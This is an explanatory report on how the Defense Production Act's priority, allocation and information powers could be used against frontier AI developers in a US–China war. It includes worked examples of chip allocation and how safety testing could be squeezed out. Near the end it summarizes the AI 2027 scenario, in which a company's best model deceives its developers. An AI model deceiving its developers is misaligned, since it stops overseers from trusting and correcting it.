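# The Defense Production Act and emergency powers over AI developers in a US–China war

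## What the Defense Production Act is and how it came about

The Defense Production Act is a 1950 US law that lets the president direct and finance private production for national defense. The government can require companies to fill its orders first, decide who receives scarce goods, pay for new production lines and demand information from businesses. Presidents of both parties have used the law for goods ranging from missiles to baby formula, as the Congressional Research Service noted in *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

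If the United States and China went to war, the companies that build advanced AI would be obvious candidates for such orders. The government could use the Act either to override AI safety rules or to enforce them. Ordering a company to deliver a model to the armed forces ahead of its release schedule could cut short the testing planned for those months. But the government could also use its power to compel information to demand the company's test results. Much depends on which power the president uses and which department exercises it.

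A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Training and running these models takes compute, meaning chips and the data-center capacity that houses them. Training produces model weights, the learned numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone who has the weights and enough compute can run or alter the model without the developer's help, so a developer gives up far more by handing over weights than by selling access. Civilian AI safety rules are non-military laws and government programs that require or ask developers to test, report on or limit their models. They include state laws that require large developers to publish safety plans.

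### From the Second World War to Korea

The Act's central power was already in the Second War Powers Act of 1942, which let the president allocate scarce materials "in such manner, upon such conditions and to such extent" as he thought necessary. The War Production Board, which ran the industrial side of the war, used that power to direct steel, copper and aluminum to arms plants and away from consumer goods. Congress let most of these controls expire after the war.

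North Korea invaded the South on June 25, 1950, and President Truman signed the Defense Production Act on September 8. Its section on allocation repeated the 1942 wording almost unchanged, and officials were soon rationing metals again. But the act went well beyond priorities and allocations, with seven titles that together gave the president some control over most of the economy.

| Title | Subject in 1950 | Status |
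|---|---|---|
| I | Priorities and allocations | In force, with an expiry date |
| II | Requisition of property | Lapsed in 1953 |
| III | Expansion of productive capacity and supply | In force, with an expiry date |
| IV | Price and wage controls | Lapsed in 1953 |
| V | Settlement of labor disputes | Lapsed in 1953 |
| VI | Control of credit | Lapsed in 1953 |
| VII | General provisions | In force, mostly with an expiry date |

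The loss of Title II, which had let the government requisition property, matters most for AI. The Act still lets the government prioritize orders, fund production and collect information, but a president who wanted to take over a developer's data centers would have to find authority elsewhere, as Truman tried and failed to do when he seized the steel mills in 1952.

### The three titles that remain

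Title I bears most directly on an AI company's daily work. *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* (Levin 2025), a Congressional Research Service analyst's testimony to a House subcommittee, sets out the text of section 101(a), which contains two powers. The first, over priority, lets the president require a company to perform a contract he deems "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" before any other work, and require anyone he finds capable of performing the contract to accept it. A company cannot refuse such an order merely because it would rather serve another customer, although the regulations allow some practical exemptions. The government can also give priority to a contract between two private firms, such as a defense contractor and its supplier. The power does not cover employment contracts, so an official could order a lab to deliver a service but could not use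 section 101 to order a particular engineer to work on it.

The other power in section 101(a) is allocation, which means deciding who gets a material, service or facility, how much of it and on what conditions. The government exercises both powers mainly through the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, a set of Commerce Department regulations under which agencies attach a rating and a delivery date to their purchase orders.

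Title III lets the president make or guarantee loans, buy goods or promise to buy them, subsidize domestic materials and install equipment in privately owned plants. He must first personally determine that the item is essential to national defense, that industry cannot reasonably be expected to supply it in time without help, and that Title III offers the most cost-effective, expedient and practical way to get it. He must also notify the responsible committees of Congress, and he needs prior authorization from Congress once the actions under one determination pass $50 million. The president may waive all these requirements during a declared national emergency, or when he judges that a shortfall would severely impair national defense. By Levin's figures, Congress put about $952 million into the Title III fund in fiscal years 2010 through 2019, and at least $4.4 billion in the six years that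 followed.

Title VII contains the Act's definitions and several other powers. Section 705 lets the president obtain information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", and the Biden administration relied on it in 2023 to require reports from AI developers. Section 707 protects companies from damages and penalties for conduct that results from obeying an order under the Act. Section 708 lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements in which competitors cooperate on a defense need with protection from antitrust law. Section 721 is the legal basis for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American companies. The title also lets the government train a reserve of volunteer executives in advance and appoint them to federal posts in an emergency.

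### What counts as national defense

Almost all of these powers depend on the meaning of "national defense", which the U.S. Code defines broadly. The definition centers on military and energy production, but it also covers stockpiling, space, homeland security, help to foreign nations with their armed forces or critical infrastructure, and "any directly related activity". A second sentence adds emergency preparedness under the main federal disaster-relief law and "critical infrastructure protection and restoration".

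Congress has expanded the Act's definition of national defense in stages. In 1953 it added construction, stockpiling and military assistance to foreign nations. It added space in 1970, disaster preparedness in 1994, the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure in 2003, and homeland security and infrastructure assistance abroad in 2009. A bill in the current Congress would add housing. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) objects that administrations of both parties now subsidize favored industries under an "ever-expanding definition of national defense".

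The breadth of the Act's definition of national defense hardly matters for a military AI system in a war with China, because any version would clearly cover it. The breadth matters more for orders with a protective purpose. Congress defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets, "whether physical or cyber-based", whose loss would have a debilitating impact on national security, including economic security and public health. An administration that wanted developers to test whether their models could help an attacker bring down a power grid could plausibly call that infrastructure protection. Such a safety requirement would therefore probably rest on the same language that critics regard as a license for industrial policy.

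The related definitions are also broad, though Congress wrote them with factories in mind. "Materials" include components, products and technical information ancillary to their use. "Facilities" cover nearly all buildings other than farms, churches and private homes. "Services" include any effort needed for national defense programs. The president can also designate any technology as critical. Chips clearly count as materials and data centers as facilities, and access to a running model looks like a service. Model weights are harder to classify, since a file of learned numbers might count as a product, as technical information, or as neither.

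The president can use these powers without a war or a declared emergency. Section 101(a) requires only that the president deem their use necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. After the hurricanes of 2017, the Federal Emergency Management Agency issued 515 priority-rated orders and contracts in about three months, for work such as building housing and restoring electrical systems. In April 2020, the health department used Title I for a $489.4 million contract with General Motors for 30,000 ventilators. More recently, the White House found in *Promoting the National Defense by Ensuring an Adequate Supply of Elemental Phosphorus* that a family of weedkillers met the Act's test for controlling distribution in the civilian market. In October 2026, President Trump invoked the Act to raise oil output (Jeyaretnam, 2026, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*).

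These episodes show that the Act can cover many subjects. They are weaker evidence of how far the government may go in compelling a company, because a supplier that wants the business has no reason to test the limits in court. Title I is already available in peacetime, but a war with China would give the president stronger reasons to use it against companies that object, and would probably make judges more reluctant to second-guess him. The clearest formal change would be in Title III, which lets him waive the usual findings and spending limits in a declared emergency.

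### Who wields the powers

Congress gave the powers to the president, and presidents have delegated most of them to cabinet secretaries. The current division comes from Barack Obama's *Executive Order 13603* (2012). The law firm Covington's *Adjusting Certain Delegations* (2026) compares the order to an operating manual for the Act. For priorities and allocations, Obama assigned food to the Secretary of Agriculture, energy to the Secretary of Energy, health resources to the Secretary of Health and Human Services, civil transportation to the Secretary of Transportation, and water to the Secretary of Defense. The Secretary of Commerce received "all other materials, services, and facilities, including construction materials".

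That list does not mention computing, and no other department's entry fits chips, cloud services or access to a model. They would most likely fall under Commerce's residual category. Commerce had the same category before 2012, under an order the Clinton White House issued in 1994.

The Pentagon still has considerable power under this arrangement, because control over a resource is separate from the decision about which programs deserve it. Suppose the armed forces wanted a developer's models for analyzing satellite images. The Secretary of Defense would first determine in writing that the program was necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense, which he can do for military production and directly related activities. Commerce, which is responsible for the resource, writes the regulations and authorizes other agencies to place ratings on orders for approved programs. The Pentagon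 could then send the developer a rated order itself. If two programs needed the same scarce compute, Commerce would ask the secretaries who had approved them to rank them by operational urgency. If those secretaries couldn't agree, the dispute would go to the president. The Secretary of Homeland Security makes the written determination for programs outside defense and energy, which would probably include a safety-testing program with a civilian purpose.

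Other officials are responsible for electricity, which large data centers use in great quantities, and Trump amended that part of the order twice in 2026. In March, *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (2026) let the Energy secretary use certain powers that had mostly belonged to Commerce to maximize domestic energy supply. In September, a second order with the same title let the Secretary of the Interior act on energy independently of the Energy secretary. The Department of the Interior's *Interior Priorities and Allocation System* (2026), an interim rule scheduled for publication on December 4, sets out procedures for placing rated orders and allocating energy. Neither amendment changed the residual category. In wartime, a developer could therefore receive orders about its compute under Commerce's rules while another department decided how much power its data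 center got.

Commerce's role offers little protection to a developer that would rather deal with a civilian department. The division of authority between departments exists only by executive order, so a president can change it by issuing another. In the weedkiller order, Trump wrote that his instructions applied "notwithstanding" Executive Order 13603, and he could do the same for compute.

### An act that keeps expiring

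Congress has never made the Act's main powers permanent. Most of the Act has an expiry date, and the Congressional Research Service counts at least 53 renewals since 1950. Congress has let those provisions lapse twice in the past forty years. The first lapse ran from October 1990 to August 1991, spanning the whole Gulf War, during which the government relied on older procurement laws. Congress later renewed the Act retroactively. The second lapse ran from October to November 2025.

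Since then, Congress has renewed the Act only for short periods. The first extension ran to January 30, 2026. In December 2025, Congress used the annual defense authorization act to extend it to September 30, 2026. A stopgap spending bill then extended it to December 11, 2026, in a part titled *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). The House cleared the stopgap on September 1, as Roll Call reported in *Funding extension clears House, avoiding shutdown threat* (2026). At the end of November, Congress had still not passed a successor. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) described talk of another stopgap, with the White House suggesting March 31 as its end and some Democrats preferring February. A new spending bill would renew the Act only if Congress wrote the extension into it, as the Senate committee did in the summer.

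Four provisions of the Act would stay in force even if the rest lapsed. One is section 104, under which the Act does not authorize wage or price controls without a joint resolution of Congress. It also restricts the use of Title I to make private parties help with chemical or biological warfare. The other three are the liability shield in section 707, the voluntary agreements in section 708 and the foreign-investment reviews in section 721. Another lapse would end the president's authority to issue new priority orders and allocations, to finance production under Title III and to demand information under section 705. AI developers could still cooperate under a government-sponsored agreement, and a company that had already obeyed an order could still invoke the liability shield.

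## How a priority order would work on an AI company

A priority order under the Act usually looks like an ordinary purchase order with a few extra lines. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the system, and its rules are in the Code of Federal Regulations under *Defense Priorities and Allocations System*. The Pentagon estimated around 2020 that it places roughly 300,000 of these "rated orders" a year, so defense contractors handle them routinely. They would be less familiar to a developer whose customers are mostly civilian, and some of the rules suit a factory much better than an AI company.

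### What makes an order valid

Commerce has authorized the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, to assign priority ratings to orders for approved programs. A private company may place a rated order only if it has received one itself or has official permission.

A valid order has four elements: a priority rating, a required delivery date, an authorized person's signature, and a statement that the order is certified for national defense use and that the recipient must follow the rules. A general demand that a developer put the military first would not qualify.

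The rating combines a level of priority, DO or DX, with a symbol for the program. A1 means aircraft, for example, and A7 means electronic and communications equipment. As of September 2025 the list of symbols had no entry for AI, so the Pentagon would probably have to use A7 or C9, the symbol for "miscellaneous". The choice would not affect the order's rank, because the symbols carry no priority of their own.

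A priority-rated order must give a specific delivery date, so an official can't write "immediately" or "as soon as possible". That is awkward for an AI model, because customers usually buy continuing access, not a shipment. The rules cover standing agreements under which a buyer draws supplies from time to time. Each purchase order under such an agreement must state its own delivery date, and it counts as rated only from the day the supplier receives it. A Pentagon subscription to a model would probably need similar orders, each with a start date and a volume of use.

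A DO-rated order goes ahead of all unrated work, and a DX-rated order goes ahead of both. *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024) changed the Bureau's sample DX rating to DX-A2, the code for missiles and space, because that rating was "more commonly used". Commerce can also issue a directive, an order to do or stop doing something specific, which outranks a DX order unless the directive provides otherwise.

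### Accepting and refusing

A company has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order, and it must give written reasons for a rejection. The limit can fall to six hours for an emergency-preparedness order after a disaster, or 12 hours when one is imminent. Disasters are defined to include "man-caused" events, so if a Chinese cyberattack shut down part of the power grid, an agency that wanted a model's help with the repairs could plausibly set the six-hour limit. For an ordinary military purchase, the company would still have 10 or 15 working days, even in wartime.

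The company must generally accept a priority order, and it may not charge more than it does for comparable unrated orders or impose different terms. If it cannot meet the requested delivery date, it must reject that date and offer the earliest one it can meet. It may offer a later date because of a conflict with an earlier order of equal or higher rating, but not because of a conflict with unrated or lower-rated work, such as using its chips to train its next model.

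The rules also list five grounds on which a company may refuse if it chooses, as long as it treats its customers alike.

| Ground for refusal | How it might arise at an AI developer |
|---|---|
| The buyer will not or cannot meet the regular terms of sale or payment | An agency rejects the standard contract |
| The company does not supply the item or perform the service | An agency wants a kind of model the developer has never offered |
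| The company makes or holds the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in two years | An agency wants to rent chips that the developer has used only for its own work |
| The buyer, unless it is the US government, makes the item or performs the service itself | A rival developer with a defense contract orders the same service |
| Filling the order would violate another Commerce order or rule under the Act or related laws | Commerce has already directed the developer to use the chips for something else |

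The grounds for refusing orders for unsupplied and own-use items could matter for safety. If an agency ordered a model that a developer had trained but was still testing, and had sold access to nobody, the developer could argue that it did not yet supply the model. The own-use ground weakens once a company starts selling the item. A company that has sold some of an item must accept rated orders up to the quantity or share of production that it sold in the past two years, whichever is greater. A developer that had rented out 5,000 chips in that period could therefore have to provide at least that much capacity.

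Commerce can override any of these grounds for refusal, since all of them apply "unless otherwise directed by Commerce". The wording about items "not supplied" is at the center of a legal dispute over whether the government can demand a model without its safeguards. A developer may refuse an order that conflicts with another Commerce order under the Act, but the list does not mention state safety laws or a company's own testing policy.

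Willfully violating a priority order is a crime under Section 103 of the Act, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The Selective Service Act, which also authorizes defense orders, allows up to $50,000 and three years. The fines are trivial for a large AI company, but the prison terms are a serious threat to its executives. The government can also ask a court for an injunction. Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor, analyzed the Pentagon's threat to use the Act against Anthropic in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, and expected that a developer would most likely comply under protest and immediately seek a temporary restraining order.

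A company can also ask Commerce for an exception if an order causes it exceptional hardship or produces results contrary to the Act's intent. Commerce has 25 working days to respond, and the company must keep complying with the order in the meantime unless Commerce grants interim relief in writing. A developer could argue that an order was displacing tests that also had a defense purpose, but those tests might be on hold for five weeks before it got an answer.

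### How the rating travels through the AI supply chain

A company that receives a rated order must generally place rated orders with its own suppliers for whatever it needs to fill the order, and those suppliers must do the same. In an example from the rules, a manufacturer of a ship's navigation system must use the customer's rating when it buys the semiconductors. Purchases below a certain limit are exempt if the supplies will arrive on time anyway. The 2024 revision set the limit at $125,000 or half of a federal purchasing threshold, whichever is greater.

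Chips that go into a weapon or a radar set fit this system well. A chipmaker that couldn't otherwise meet a rated order on time might have to divert finished processors it was about to ship to an AI developer. The developer would then lose chips without receiving a rated order itself.

A developer with a rated order for model access would probably need special permission to use that rating to buy more chips for its data center. A rating does not automatically extend to "production equipment", which the rules define as capital equipment that a company uses to make goods or furnish services, provided that each item costs at least $2,500 and should last more than a year. The processors that run advanced models probably meet that definition. Under *Special Priorities Assistance*, another part of the Code of Federal Regulations, a company may also have to request a rating for computers that are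 not production items and for the expansion of plant facilities. For a Pentagon program, the company would send the request to the Pentagon.

A company must use its rating to obtain services it needs to fill a rated order, and cloud capacity looks like such a service. A developer could therefore get priority from a cloud company more easily than from a chipmaker. Cloud companies that also train models could not avoid this requirement by treating the work as internal, because the rules cover deliveries between divisions of the same company.

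If the government placed a rated order for the construction of a data center, the rating would cover building materials that became part of the project. A developer expanding without such an order would need permission to use a rating for those materials. Commerce's rules do not cover electricity, water, or some communications services, which could include the links between data centers.

The rating also does not bind companies outside the United States. The Pentagon has arrangements with countries including Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands that let it request priority delivery from companies there, but it has none with Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and is the most likely place for a war with China to start. A DX rating could move an American buyer ahead of other American buyers for chips already in the country, but it could not compel a Taiwanese factory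 to make more.

The priority power best fits access to a developer's existing models. Rozenshtein describes this use as queue-jumping, in which the government gets the same product as everyone else, but first. He considers that authority well established and notes that agencies regularly use it to buy software and IT services. Demands for new products, or for existing ones on new terms, are far more contested. These include demands for model weights that the developer has never sold.

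### An invented example: who gets 100,000 chips

Suppose a developer uses 60,000 of its 100,000 chips to train its next model, 30,000 to serve customers and 10,000 to test its models for safety. None of this work has a rating. The Pentagon then places a DX-rated order for access to a model the developer already sells, and filling the order would take 50,000 chips.

The developer has to accept the order if it can meet the date. It may first try to rent the extra capacity, using the DX rating to get ahead of a cloud company's other customers. If it succeeds, its own work can continue, because a company has to reschedule other work only when it cannot otherwise meet the date. In a war, though, other rated orders might already have taken the spare capacity. The developer would then have 50,000 chips left for work that had used all 100,000.

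If the developer keeps serving its customers in full, training and safety testing must share 20,000 chips instead of the 70,000 they used before. The table shows some ways the developer could divide the remaining chips.

| Decision | Pentagon | Customers | Training | Safety testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the order | 0 | 30,000 | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| Cut training and testing in proportion | 50,000 | 30,000 | about 17,100 | about 2,900 |
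| Leave testing whole | 50,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Stop testing | 50,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 0 |
| Cut customers as well | 50,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 |

All four responses comply with the order, which determines what the company must do first but leaves it to decide what other work to cut back or delay. Commercial pressure would tend to lead the company to protect service to its customers, who pay and have contracts, although the Act would relieve some of that pressure by shielding the company from damages for contracts broken because of an order. The company would also have a strong reason to protect training, since a developer that falls behind its rivals may not easily catch up. Safety testing has no outside buyer and often no fixed deadline, so a priority order could lead the company to cut it back even if no one in the government had decided that it should.

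The harm from this would depend on what happened to training. If the developer cut computing power for testing and training by the same proportion, tests that used to take four weeks would take about 14, assuming computing power were the only constraint. But training would slow by the same factor, so the next model would also reach testing later. The danger would be greater if the developer protected its training run at the expense of testing, or if the Pentagon set a fixed date for the next model, because a new model could then be ready for use before the developer had properly examined it.

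### Writing an order that protects the testing

The Pentagon could avoid much of this by drafting its order differently. It could include test results in the purchase, so that the chips used to produce them counted toward filling the order. It could also ask for less. The rules already forbid using a rated order to get more than the buyer needs, or to get it earlier than necessary, and an official who took those limits seriously might find that 40,000 chips' worth of access was enough. But tests written into a military contract would probably focus on whether the model worked for the military, and might omit risks to the public.

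Another agency could buy the testing directly. The Department of Homeland Security could place a DO-rated order for an assessment of whether a model would help someone attack a water system. The rating would put the tests, which use 10,000 chips in the example, ahead of training and ordinary customers. Customers could still keep their 30,000 chips, and training would get the last 10,000. But a DO order yields to a DX order, so if the Pentagon placed a second DX order that took 45,000 chips, only 5,000 would remain for the tests. A developer that did not sell safety testing as a service might also be entitled to refuse the order, though one that wanted to protect its safety team would have good reason to accept it.

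The strongest protection would be a Commerce directive telling the developer to keep 10,000 chips on safety testing. The directive would take precedence over DX orders, and the developer would have grounds to reject any rated order that it could fill only by violating it. Commerce used a directive under these rules in August 2026 to restrict exports of tungsten scrap and black mass, a recyclable battery material (Rosenbaum, Tabor and colleagues, 2026). That directive fell under the separate power to allocate scarce goods, which has its own conditions. To protect safety testing, officials would have to tie it to an approved defense program, and the rules don't require them to try.

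### The proposal to give AI the top rating

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed using the priority power for AI on a much larger scale. Its *2024 Report to Congress* recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as systems that match or exceed human abilities across all cognitive domains. Congress would fund multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-center companies, and would direct the Secretary of Defense to give a "DX Rating" to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" so that the project received national priority. All 12 commissioners voted for the report.

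Their main reason was the advantage of moving first. The report warned that whichever country led in key technologies would shift the balance of power in its favor, and that China was advancing rapidly in AI, though it found the United States ahead in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, told Axios (2025) that the country should assume China could surprise it at any time and should not rely on intelligence agencies for a warning. Asked whether humans might lose control of such systems, he acknowledged "risks along the way" but said he would rather the American government had the capability than China's. Randall Schriver, the commission's vice chair, was more worried about complacency than about a lack of regulation.

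Critics of the proposal attacked both its evidence and its goal. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* said the case for a militarized race rested on "threadbare evidence". In *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024), the physicist Max Tegmark called a race to AGI "a suicide race". Tong's Reuters report, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, noted that the commission stressed public-private partnerships but gave no specific investment strategies.

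The rating would be hard to apply as the commission worded it. Under Commerce's rules, a rating attaches to an order for an approved program, and an "ecosystem" is neither an order nor a program. The Pentagon would first have to define and approve an AGI project. DX-rated orders for that project would then outrank DO-rated orders for ships, aircraft and radar sets, many of which also need chips. Each DX rating would give less of an advantage as more orders received one, because suppliers settle conflicts between DX orders by delivery date and then by date of receipt.

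The effect on safety would depend on how officials defined the project. In the example of the 100,000 chips, a DX rating on the training run would put the run ahead of both customers and safety testing. If the project included safety testing, the tests could have the same rating. The commission's recommendation did not specify whether the project would include safety testing.

By February 2025 the commissioners were still circulating the report among lawmakers and officials, while Congress was mostly busy with a budget bill. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) covers the main House bill to renew the Act, and none of the changes to Title I it describes would give AI a DX rating. The bill, which the House Financial Services Committee approved 41–0 in April 2026, would instead let the president use the priority power only in a declared national emergency,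 natural disaster or public health emergency. A president at war with China could easily declare an emergency, so the limit would matter most in the months before the war, when a government might want to start moving AI companies onto military work.

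## Allocating chips, computing power and model access

Allocation gives the government more control than a priority order does. Section 101(a) lets the president divide up materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary or appropriate for national defense. In the example of the 100,000 chips, a DX order put the Pentagon first and left the developer to decide what else to cut. With an allocation, an official could make that decision, for example by assigning some chips to customers, some to safety testing and none to training.

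Commerce's rules treat allocation as a last resort. Officials may allocate a resource only if priority orders cannot secure enough of it for national defense, or if relying on those orders would cause severe and prolonged disruption to the normal economy. They must first write a plan that identifies the suppliers, sets start and end dates and estimates the effect on the civilian market. An allocation order outranks every priority order, and companies cannot reject it on the grounds that apply to priority orders. A company that cannot fully comply must explain why and do as much as it can.

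The rules provide for three kinds of allocation order.

| Form | What the company must do | Possible use in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Set-aside | Reserve capacity for rated orders that have not yet arrived | A cloud company keeps a fifth of its newest chips free for the armed forces |
| Directive | Take a specified action, or stop taking one | A developer halts a training run and moves the chips to defense work |
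| Allotment | Stay within a maximum quantity for a specified use | A developer trains new models on no more than 30,000 chips |

An allotment is the closest thing in the Act to a legal cap on training compute. Officials could also ration access to a finished model. If a model were unusually good at finding security holes in software, they could issue a directive requiring the developer to reserve it for the armed forces, or to serve power companies first so that those companies could fix their systems before Chinese hackers broke in. Whether the government can also demand a changed version of the model is a separate dispute.

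### When the president must make findings

Section 101(b) bars the government from using these powers to control the "general distribution" of a material among civilian buyers unless the president makes two findings. The first is that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense. The second is that the government cannot otherwise meet its defense needs without disrupting normal civilian distribution badly enough to cause appreciable hardship. Congress added this limit in 1953, while dismantling the Korean War controls.

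The statute's text requires the two findings only for control of general distribution, but the Congressional Research Service wrote in its August 2026 overview that the president may not use Title I at all without them. On that reading, the Pentagon would need a finding of scarcity behind each of its roughly 300,000 rated orders a year, including orders for parts that nobody else wants, and agencies don't work that way.

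If Commerce divided all new AI chips among cloud companies, hospitals, banks and developers, it would be controlling general distribution and would need the findings required by section 101(b). It probably would not need them to make one developer turn half of a data center over to defense work. Section 101(b) also refers to "material", while section 101(a) covers services and facilities too, so a plan to ration rented compute or access to models might need no findings. A cloud company could reply that rationing rented compute still controls the distribution of chips, because most chips reach their users through rental, and a court might agree.

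The government has little trouble making the findings when it does need them. In March 2020, President Trump found in a single sentence of an executive order that protective equipment and ventilators met both criteria. He made the same finding for meat and poultry a month later, and for a family of weedkillers in 2026. If a war cut off Taiwan's chip factories, few people would dispute that AI chips were scarce.

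Once the president has designated a material as scarce, section 102 of the Defense Production Act bars anyone from accumulating more of it than their business reasonably needs. If chips were designated, a developer that had bought them a year before its data centers were ready might have to justify keeping them in a warehouse.

### Steel, copper and aluminum in the Korean War

The government used allocation under the Act most heavily during the Korean War. At first it restricted particular uses of scarce materials. In October 1950, for example, the National Production Authority, a Commerce Department agency, banned new construction for amusement and recreation. It also limited how much metal manufacturers could put into consumer goods. But these orders could not guarantee that the mills would produce enough metal for everyone who held a rating. On July 1, 1951, the agency began operating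 the Controlled Materials Plan, which it modeled on a Second World War program of the same name.

The plan allocated metal each quarter. Government departments known as claimant agencies estimated how much steel, copper and aluminum their programs would need. The Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission claimed metal for weapons, other agencies claimed it for oil, electric power and transportation, and an Office of Civilian Requirements claimed it on behalf of ordinary consumers. The Defense Production Administration, which was responsible for the overall program, compared these claims with the mills' expected output and divided the metal among the agencies. Each agency then allotted its share to its contractors, which passed part of it to their own suppliers. Companies that made standard products for many customers got their allotments directly from the National Production Authority.

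A rating only determined which orders a mill filled first, whereas an allotment was meant to match metal that would actually exist, so a manufacturer could plan around it.

Makers of consumer goods were among those facing shortages. American factories sold about 6.7 million passenger cars in 1950, 5.3 million in 1951 and 4.3 million in 1952. The plan was one cause of the decline, but credit controls also discouraged buyers, and a strike closed most of the steel industry for more than seven weeks in summer 1952. The shortages eased as new plants opened. Annual primary aluminum production grew from about 719,000 short tons in 1950 to about 1.25 million in 1953. By then the government was ending most civilian controls, and car sales were back above 6 million.

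A similar plan for compute would be easier to run in one respect, because a small number of cloud companies and developers hold most of the advanced AI chips, whereas thousands of factories used steel. Checking compliance would be harder because a chip, unlike aluminum built into an aircraft, can switch from analyzing satellite images to training a commercial model within a day. Officials would have to allocate hours of chip use and rely heavily on the companies' own logs to detect cheating.

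Officials would also have to decide which uses got a separate claim. Suppose the country had 10 million AI chips available for a quarter, but claims totaled 14 million. The armed forces and intelligence agencies claimed 3 million, businesses and public services 6 million, and developers training new models 5 million. If officials met the military claim in full and cut the others by the same proportion, businesses and public services would get about 3.8 million chips and training about 3.2 million. Developers would have to take chips for safety testing out of their reduced training share, unless an agency made a separate claim for testing, as the Office of Civilian Requirements did for consumers.

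The government hardly used allocation in the decades that followed. A smaller system continued to reserve metals for military and atomic programs, but that use had also faded by the end of the Cold War. Commerce did not write its current procedures for allocation orders until 2014.

The government revived allocation in a limited form during the pandemic. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency barred companies from exporting certain respirators, surgical masks and medical gloves without its approval. The agency could let a shipment go, buy it with a rated order or send it back for sale in the United States. It did not try to decide how many masks each American hospital should get. Commerce's tungsten directive of August 2026 also restricted exports and left the domestic market alone.

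Recent administrations have been more willing to pay companies than to ration their products. In July 2025 Congress set aside $1 billion for purchases under the Act, and Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes awards from that money for coal plants, power lines and a gas pipeline. Officials would have little recent experience to draw on if they had to ration the country's computing power in a war.

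### Closing the gold mines

Allocation could also slow AI development. The closest precedent is Order L-208, which the War Production Board issued on October 8, 1942, to close most US gold mines. Gold had little military use, while copper mines were short of workers and machinery. Mine operators had seven days to stop breaking new ore and 60 days to stop everything except basic upkeep. The order exempted very small mines, and the Board lifted it in the summer of 1945.

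The Board relied on its wartime allocation power, whose wording Congress reused in the Defense Production Act. After the war, several mining companies sued for compensation, arguing that the government had taken their property. The Court of Claims agreed with some of them, but the Supreme Court reversed in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958). Justice Harold Burton stressed that the government "did not occupy, use, or in any manner take physical possession" of the mines. It had only stopped the owners from using scarce resources for a nonessential purpose, and he regarded such temporary losses as part of the ordinary burden of war. Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented, arguing that the owners had fared no better than if the government had occupied the mines.

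An order to pause large training runs could follow the same design, stopping runs above a certain size while exempting small developers and leaving companies in possession of their chips and model weights. *Central Eureka* suggests that a developer would have a weak claim to compensation, at least if the pause was temporary and freed chips for war work. The Court later held in *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002) that a 32-month freeze on building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle the landowners to compensation.

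The gold mine case gives much less support to a pause on safety grounds. The Board wanted workers and machinery to move to copper. If the government halted a training run because the model might be dangerous and left the chips idle, it would relieve no shortage. Commerce's rules allow allocation only to address a supply problem. Commerce could amend those rules and argue that a model capable of disabling power grids threatens critical infrastructure, whose protection counts as national defense. But it would be using a law about supply to prohibit a product. The Supreme Court has been skeptical of agencies that claim powers of great economic importance under old statutes, most prominently in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), although judges might well defer more to a wartime president.

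An order would be easier to defend if it also relieved a real shortage. Suppose the armed forces needed another 20,000 chips, and Commerce took all of them from training runs whose developers had not completed their safety tests. The shortage would justify taking 20,000 chips, and safety would affect only whose chips Commerce took. But the order would slow training only while the shortage lasted, and Commerce could take no more chips than the military needed.

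A pause would probably also cost a developer more than the closure cost a gold mine owner, because a half-trained model could be obsolete within months, while gold keeps its value in the ground. That might make judges more sympathetic, but Burton's reasoning depended more on who possessed the mines than on how much money their owners lost.

Politics might be a greater obstacle than the law. The Board could close the gold mines because nobody expected gold to help win the war. But a president who believed that AI might decide a war with China would have a strong reason to keep the largest training runs going and to find more chips for them.

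### Giving one developer everyone's compute

In *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast written as a story by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, a fictional American company called OpenBrain is racing a Chinese project to build AI that surpasses humans. The president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the most advanced projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's AI compute from 20 to 50 percent.

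This happens in the more hopeful of the story's two endings. OpenBrain has discovered that its best model is deceiving it, and the extra compute helps it stay ahead of China while it builds a model that its staff can monitor more easily. Concentrating compute makes caution easier in the story, but only because OpenBrain decides to use its lead that way. A company that used the same chips to train faster would reach dangerous capabilities sooner, with fewer American rivals able to check its claims. It would also leave a very small group of people in control of the most powerful systems, a danger that the story explores.

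The president could not do this under Title I quite as the story describes. The title authorizes him to allocate the use of facilities, but Congress let the power to requisition property lapse in 1953, so he would need some other authority to force five companies to sell their chips. He might not need a sale, however, because many developers rent their compute. He could direct a cloud company to move capacity from one tenant to another, leaving the hardware in place. The Act's liability shield would help protect the company if the dropped tenant sued.

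Commerce's rules would be another obstacle. They require officials to spread allocation orders equitably among suppliers and forbid them to make any company give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market. An order that closed five companies' main projects for the benefit of a sixth would probably not meet those requirements. But Commerce could change the rules, and might do so quickly in wartime.

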